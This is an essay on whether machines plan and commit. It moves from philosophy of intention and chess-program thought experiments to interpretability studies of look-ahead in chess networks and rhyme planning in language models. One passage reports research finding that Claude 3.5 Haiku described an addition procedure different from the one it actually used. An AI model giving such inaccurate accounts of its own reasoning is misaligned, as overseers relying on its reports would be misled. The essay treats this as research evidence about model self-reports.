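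*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives a formal account of commitment for artificial agents by stating when an agent may drop its goals. Those conditions matter because a thing can resist change without being committed to anything, as a boulder does when it rolls downhill until something stops it. Makowski makes a similar distinction between inertia, which is passive, and reasonable stability, which includes being ready to reconsider when the situation calls for it. The chess program needs its override for this reason, because without it the program would continue its attack while Ben took its queen.

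The role is harder to fill than this suggests, because Bratman describes it partly in terms of other mental states. For example, a person's plans have to be consistent with her beliefs, so someone who thinks a machine has no beliefs can deny that it fills the role. A defender of the machine will probably reply that beliefs are roles too, and that the program's record of the position is its belief about where the pieces are. In that case, one has to accept or reject all the roles together.

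### What a committed machine might lack

For Searle, playing the role of a commitment isn't enough to make something a commitment. Bratman's intention has what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality, because it is about San Francisco whether or not anyone interprets it that way, while the program's adopted plan is about an attack only for people who know what its symbols stand for. If commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, and Searle is right that no program supplies it, then a simulated commitment isn't a real one, however consistently the machine keeps to its plan.

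Consciousness is a less convincing requirement, at least if it means being aware of the commitment at the time. When Bratman is asleep on Saturday night, he is still committed to flying home. He also points out that people usually stick to their plans out of habit, without thinking about whether to reconsider. Searle can answer that the sleeper could become aware of his plan on waking, while the machine never could.

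In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) argues that commitment in the ordinary sense combines an intention with the endorsement of a reason for what one is doing. This requires more than a bare role, but the added requirement is not consciousness. He reads Bratman's commitment as a set of dispositions to reason and act in certain ways, and he thinks ordinary commitment involves more. Someone doodling in a coffee shop for no reason stops at once if her husband suggests leaving. If she is doodling to avoid the attention of an annoying neighbor, she may ask her husband to wait. She now endorses a reason for doodling, and her intention survives some reasons for doing something else.

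A chess program could imitate some of this. It might store the loss of the pawns around Black's king as its reason for attacking, hold to the attack more firmly while the king remains exposed, and drop it when Black finds new defenders. Whether the program would then endorse a reason or merely store one is much the same dispute as before. But Alonso's example shows that keeping to a plan for no reason is less than what people usually mean by commitment.

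Bratman also sees a difference between machines and people who reflect on what they do. He discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make the person sick but wouldn't kill them. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon they have no reason to drink. A person who foresees this will have trouble forming the intention.

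Edward McClennen argued that a rational person should be resolute and drink, because people with that policy get the money. Bratman disagrees. He thinks someone who can plainly see that it would be better to abandon a plan should abandon it, unless she has reason to distrust her judgment. But he suggests that the designer of a machine needn't worry about this, and can build in a policy of sticking to plans if that works best in the long run.

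A machine could therefore be more resolute than Bratman thinks a reasonable person should be. But the person can also ask whether keeping to the plan still makes sense. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman connects the norms of planning with a person's self-governance, which he thinks is needed to explain fully why these norms have force in a particular case. The chess program with its filter doesn't govern itself in this way. This seems to be because the program is so simple, and it remains open whether a more complicated one could examine its own habit of sticking to plans.

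### Planning a dinner

Chess makes planning look easier for a machine than it usually is. Suppose a program plans a dinner for eight o'clock, and the host has one oven and gets home at 6:30. Baked fish takes 40 minutes and a potato gratin takes 70 at a different temperature, so cooking both would take 110 minutes and have to start at 6:10. A stew takes only 80 minutes and can start at 6:40, so the program chooses the stew.

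As in chess, the program has a model, a goal and a comparison, and the list it produces is a usable plan. But nothing in the arithmetic makes it about dinner, since the same calculation would work for a potter with one kiln, two firings of 70 and 40 minutes, and a van leaving at eight.

Planning a dinner depends on particular people. The host can't replace the guests with others and still have the same dinner, and if a guest named Maria is allergic to nuts, the plan has to be about her. The host may know two Marias, and a program that checks the wrong one's allergies has made a mistake about a real person. Particular objects matter less in chess, where a bottle top can serve as a bishop. A chess program can't confuse its bishop with someone else's bishop of the same name, though it can still misjudge where to put it.

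A program that can check the shop's opening hours, message Maria and notice her reply has more claim to be planning for her than one that has only the letters of her name. Harnad would expect this grounding in the world to matter, while Searle would say that messages from Maria are only more symbols. Searle's view is more persuasive here than in chess because Maria's name refers to someone outside the program, and the program's rules don't show whom.

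Planning a dinner is also less self-contained than playing chess. Two of the guests may have quarreled last week, and the rules of cooking don't determine whether that matters. A program that doesn't account for the quarrel can still plan the oven times, and human hosts overlook quarrels too, so incomplete knowledge isn't a reason to deny that the program plans.

Commitment works much the same way for a dinner as for a chess attack, except that other people rely on it. Bratman remarks that he will be readier to arrange a lunch with someone who doesn't drop such arrangements lightly. Similarly, if the program has told guests to come at eight, it shouldn't move the dinner to nine for a slightly better menu. A program with a suitable filter could be more dependable in this respect than many human hosts, and the guests would benefit even if it didn't understand what a guest was.

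### A general with simulated troops

When a simulated general in a war game plans an attack, his steps refer to nothing real. The program compares two ways of taking a hill. In its model, crossing the river to the north succeeds eight times out of ten, and crossing to the south succeeds five times. The general orders his simulated troops north and they take the hill, but no real soldiers move.

The simulated storm has only simulated rain. If the simulated general likewise has only a simulated plan, the reason can't be the absence of real troops. Real officers also rehearse with counters on a map or troops on a screen, and an officer who compares the two crossings in such an exercise is really planning, although her orders move nobody. The government with plans for war against Albania has real plans too.

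The commander in the game has no real battle to fight. If the game's map accurately represents a real valley, a real commander could copy the plan and use it, as the traveler used the route to Paris. If the designers invented the valley, the plan would work only in the game. Either way, the comparison of eight in ten with five in ten took place and determined the order. Working out how to capture the hill is therefore like computing a forecast, even though the capture itself is simulated, like the storm.

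The general's commitment is at most partly real. A program can make him keep to the northern crossing, ignore tempting diversions, and choose supply routes that fit the plan. But on Bratman's account an intention also controls conduct, and the general's intention controls only other parts of the program. An engineer could change this by connecting his orders to real vehicles, as with the simulated elevator controller. Searle would then have to agree that the vehicles went north, though he would still deny that the general intended anything.

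The officer in the exercise also knows that the troops aren't real, and she has a purpose in planning for them, such as training. The simulated general has no view about whether his war is real. People who think planning requires understanding what the plan is for will say that this difference is why she is planning and he isn't.

### What each view implies about planning

The table sets out what the three views of the chess machine imply about planning.

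| View of the machine | Steps toward a goal | Looking ahead and choosing | Settling what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It really performs the activity | A real plan, if the steps would work | Real planning, if the comparison determines the choice | Real, if commitment is a role and the machine fills it |
| It only manipulates symbols | A plan for the people who read it | Planning only relative to its users | Absent, however firmly the machine keeps to its choice |
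| It performs the activity without a mind | A real plan | Real planning without understanding | Real if a role is enough, otherwise only an imitation |

People who say that the machine really plans have a strong case about routes and a good one about looking ahead. An ordinary game tree doesn't support the same case about commitment, because a program that starts a new search at every move looks ahead without settling anything. For commitment, they need a program that carries its decisions forward, and they must defend the claim that commitment is nothing more than a functional role.

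Searle can grant that the steps are a real plan for whoever reads them. But to deny that the machine looks ahead, he has to hold that modeling and comparing outcomes isn't planning unless the planner knows what the outcomes are. That is easier to believe about the dinner than about chess. He has a stronger case about commitment, which ordinarily involves intending to do a particular thing. But he can't use the machine's failure to stick to a strategy as evidence, because he would still deny that it had committed itself to anything if a programmer corrected that failure.

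Those who hold the middle view can say that the machine finds routes and looks ahead without understanding what it is doing. Commitment is harder for them to explain, because they must decide how much of a mind it requires. If it requires only holding to a choice and revising it for good reasons, a mindless machine can be committed to an attack. If the machine must also endorse its reasons, or know what it is attacking, it keeps to its plan without being committed to it.

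## Planning in trained networks and planning that is only described

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text will continue. It can easily write a story about a woman who plans a winning attack at chess. But the chess reply depends on the simulation being faithful, so we can ask whether a model writing this story does any of the woman's planning itself.

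### Three ways to write about a chess player

Suppose the model writes only that "she found a brilliant winning line," without giving any moves. The sentence describes planning, but writing it doesn't require planning a chess attack, just as writing that it rained all night doesn't require water. There needn't be any position for her to have analyzed. A novelist who has never played chess could write the same sentence, and could change "winning" to "losing" without reconsidering any moves.

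Now suppose the model describes the position and gives the moves. The woman puts her knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and she moves her rook to h4, which is checkmate. If the moves are legal and strong, the story contains a usable plan, as the simulated trip to Paris contained a usable route. But the model may have copied the moves from a game in its training data, or recognized a familiar arrangement of pieces, without working out what would happen after the pawn took the knight.

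The model might also have chosen the knight move because it represented the position with the rook on h4 and compared it with where other moves would lead. In that case it looked ahead, as the woman does in the story. The words on the page could be exactly the same if it had copied the moves. To tell the difference, one has to find out what would have changed the choice. If Black had a bishop that could capture the rook on h4, a model that looked ahead should keep its knight, while one that repeated a remembered pattern might still give the knight away.

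The model could also write out the woman's reasoning, including the pawn's capture and the mate that follows. This writing may be part of the search if the model uses it to pick the move, much as a person uses pencil and paper, or it may have no effect on the choice. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1. A model's correct description of a procedure is therefore weak evidence that it used that procedure.

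How much a faithful simulation must reproduce depends on the player. Anna, the club player whose habits the programmers copied, rarely looks more than two moves ahead. A language model that found the best move and then swapped it for one of her typical mistakes would play like Anna, but it would not choose its moves the way she does.

### Language models as simulators of characters

In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a language model simulates characters, and that a character may be an agent even if the model isn't one. The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts this idea with what earlier writers on AI safety had imagined, namely an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions, none of which janus thought described a language model. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking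 of a chatbot as playing a role or, more exactly, as keeping open a range of roles that would fit the conversation so far.

These accounts help explain why the same model can write both a grandmaster and a beginner, but they don't settle how it does so. Denis's distinction between simulating by pretending and simulating by reproducing applies to planning too, because a model can play the role of a planner either by writing a sentence with no moves in it or by looking ahead. A model may learn to predict text by carrying out the process that produced it, or by using a shortcut. If planning does occur, whether it belongs to the model or to the character is a further question.

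### Grandmaster chess without a search

Strong moves don't show that anything searched for them during the game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to make about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, one for each legal move in each position. They then trained a neural network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the estimate from the position and the proposed move. During a game, the network rates each legal move and the program plays the highest-rated one. The program never generates the opponent's replies.

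In fast games against people on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain the result.

The researchers call this amortized planning. Stockfish searched beforehand, and the network learned to approximate what the search would find. Similarly, a student who has studied thousands of her teacher's analyses may see that a sacrifice works, without calculating it out.

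The program was bad at finishing games it was winning. In the training data, every forced mate counted as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The program also kept no record of its earlier moves, so it could begin one mate, switch to another, and end up drawing. It had no settled intention of the kind Bratman describes. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever both the program and Stockfish gave all five at least a 99% chance of winning. The rating of 2895 therefore seems to include some help from a search engine in positions that were already won.

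Ruoss and colleagues removed the search from the program that uses the network. The network itself may still look ahead, since it passes each position through many layers of calculation before rating it.

### Looking inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves. This part takes in one position and gives each legal move a probability after a single pass through 15 layers. Throughout the pass it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the numbers for one square at a time.

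The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network could solve but a weaker version of it could not. The knight sacrifice on g6 is from one of these puzzles. The rook reaches h4 on the third move, counting each side's turn as a move. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the mate, then the information it stores about h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

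To test this, the researchers slightly altered a copy of each position in a way that greatly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. Doing this for the square of the third move, in layer 10, lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. They also tested the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's square and the altered one. Replacing the numbers for the most influential of these lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

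They also found that one of the network's 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares, often carries this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple decoder to read the third move from the network's numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random numbers.

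The experiments that changed the network's choice are better evidence than the decoder, which might pick up information the network never uses. They show that something about a later position helps determine the present move, at least in difficult puzzles the network gets right. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle, so the experiments don't show that the network compares lines of play. In the small game tree with moves A and B, the equivalent would be showing that the position after A affects the choice of A, without showing that the program also evaluates B.

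*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that the network compares lines of play. Cruz examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Interfering with the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it had been evaluating both. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a decoder read the seventh much less accurately.

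Cruz's results varied a good deal with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Unlike a classical game-tree search, the network therefore doesn't seem to apply the same procedure to every position. People don't apply the same procedure to every position either, so this is little reason to deny that the network looks ahead.

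### A winning move found and then dropped

A network can look ahead without the result determining its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the network finally chose another. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

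The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead. The winning continuation was present in the network and affected the probability of the right first move, but not enough to make the network play it. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the later layers favored safe play. When they adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

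This complicates the idea that looking ahead is real planning if the comparison determines the choice. It would be misleading to say that the network didn't look ahead in these puzzles, or that it chose its move by looking ahead. Similarly, if a person sees that a sacrifice wins but plays safe, we might say that she had a plan and didn't follow it. For the network, it seems clearer to say that one part of the planning process took place and another part failed.

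It also affects what would count as a faithful simulation of Anna. If she overlooks sacrifices because she never considers them, a network that finds them and then rejects them arrives at her move through a different process.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Leela's network learned only chess. The closest evidence about planning in a model that writes stories comes from poetry, because a line is easier to rhyme if the model chooses the ending before it writes the beginning.

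In the same 2025 study that examined addition, the Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers found activity linked to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

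The researchers then suppressed this activity and added activity linked to "green." *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the change affected the last word only when made at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, 70% of the time the model ended its line with the word they had added. The researchers could also change the words that led up to the rhyme, so the model seems to have been writing toward a particular ending. However, they found signs of a planned word in only about half the poems.

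The rhyme experiment gives better evidence of choosing an end in advance than of comparing outcomes. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were available at the line break, but this doesn't show that the model worked out the line each word would lead to and picked the better one.

It also complicates the sentence about the brilliant winning line. A model might select the word "winning" before it writes "brilliant," and so plan the sentence in a small way. But it would have represented only which words to use. It wouldn't have planned a game of chess, as the woman in the story does when she thinks about where to put her pieces.

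### What happens in other language models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. They argue that reading a future word from the model's internal activity isn't enough to show planning, because a decoder can predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although that model has nothing to plan.

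Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is." The next word should be "an," but only because "accountant" comes after it. Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When the researchers switched off the activity linked to words like "accountant," models that had chosen "an" correctly did so less often. The models did much better in cases they had failed when the researchers made that activity five times as strong.

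Rhymes were harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. Ameisen works at Anthropic, so the study isn't wholly independent of the original, but it found much less planning in these models than Anthropic had reported in its own models.

Other researchers have also found mixed results. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, report that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised on the poetry task in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. When writing code, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a component of the larger Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night." In couplets with that rhyme, the component is also active at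 the line break after the first line, when the model still needs a rhyme, but not after the second. A similar component in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of about the same size, isn't active at line breaks in this way.

Larger models seem to show stronger signs of preparation at a line break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained decoders on 1,000 couplets and compared their accuracy at the line break and at the first position of the new line. Higher accuracy at the line break suggests that the model has prepared something there. In the Gemma-3 family, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models showed a clear difference. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, though, this is evidence that a model has information it could use for planning, not yet that it plans.

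In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin reported that he had reproduced Anthropic's finding on two small open models. In July 2026 he added a note narrowing the claim. His result resembled Anthropic's in that the intervention worked at only one position, but that position came immediately before the rhyming word, whereas Anthropic's came before the whole line. Pushing a model toward a word just before it writes the word doesn't show that it had planned anything.

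Jacopin then let small models write the whole line after he intervened at the line break. In one set of 720 samples, the word he added became the first word of the line 703 times, and the rhyme at the end did not change. In another test, he replaced all of a model's internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem that needed a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activity alone.

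Jacopin calls his result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation." That seems right, because his models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than Claude 3.5 Haiku. His method of finding the relevant activity also favored components that make a model write a word immediately, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. However, replacing all the activity at the line break should have caught such a plan. The original finding still depends largely on one company's study of its own model, which outsiders can't inspect.

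### Scores on chess and other games

Test scores are available for more models than these experiments cover, but they show less about how a model chooses its moves. Ruoss and colleagues tested an older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which solved 66.5% of the chess puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against other programs. They left out GPT-4, a more capable writer, because it had struggled in earlier tests to finish a game without making illegal moves.

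*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 games adapted from popular apps. It compared the models with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. The models got the same amount of playing time, but the game paused every second so they could choose their next actions. The best model's average score was 8.5% of the typical human score. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning, or working out how the game behaved.

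These scores date from the beginning of 2026, and companies have since released more capable models. The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of planning, because games that require planning usually require other abilities too. For example, a model that misreads the screen will lose however well it plans.

To find out whether a model plans, researchers have to change what it represents about the future and see whether its present choice changes too. Even a perfect test of playing strength wouldn't settle the question.

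### What the experiments can't detect

Suppose researchers examine a language model while it writes the story and find that it puts the knight on g6 because of the mate on h4, after comparing that line with others. The model would then be faithfully simulating the woman's planning at the level of detail where planning means representing later positions and choosing among them. It still wouldn't reproduce her ten minutes of doubt before the move, or anything her neurons do.

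Searle could accept all of this and still say of the network's numbers, as he did of Deep Blue's symbols, that they are about chess only for the people who interpret them. If the man in his Chess Room did the network's arithmetic by hand and someone secretly replaced the numbers for h4, he would hand out a different move without knowing that he had been about to give checkmate. The experiment would therefore give the same result whether or not the network had the intentionality that Searle thinks it lacks.

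The experimental results for "rabbit" and "accountant" do count against the more modest claim about what happens inside the machine, namely that a language model can only describe planning and never do any.
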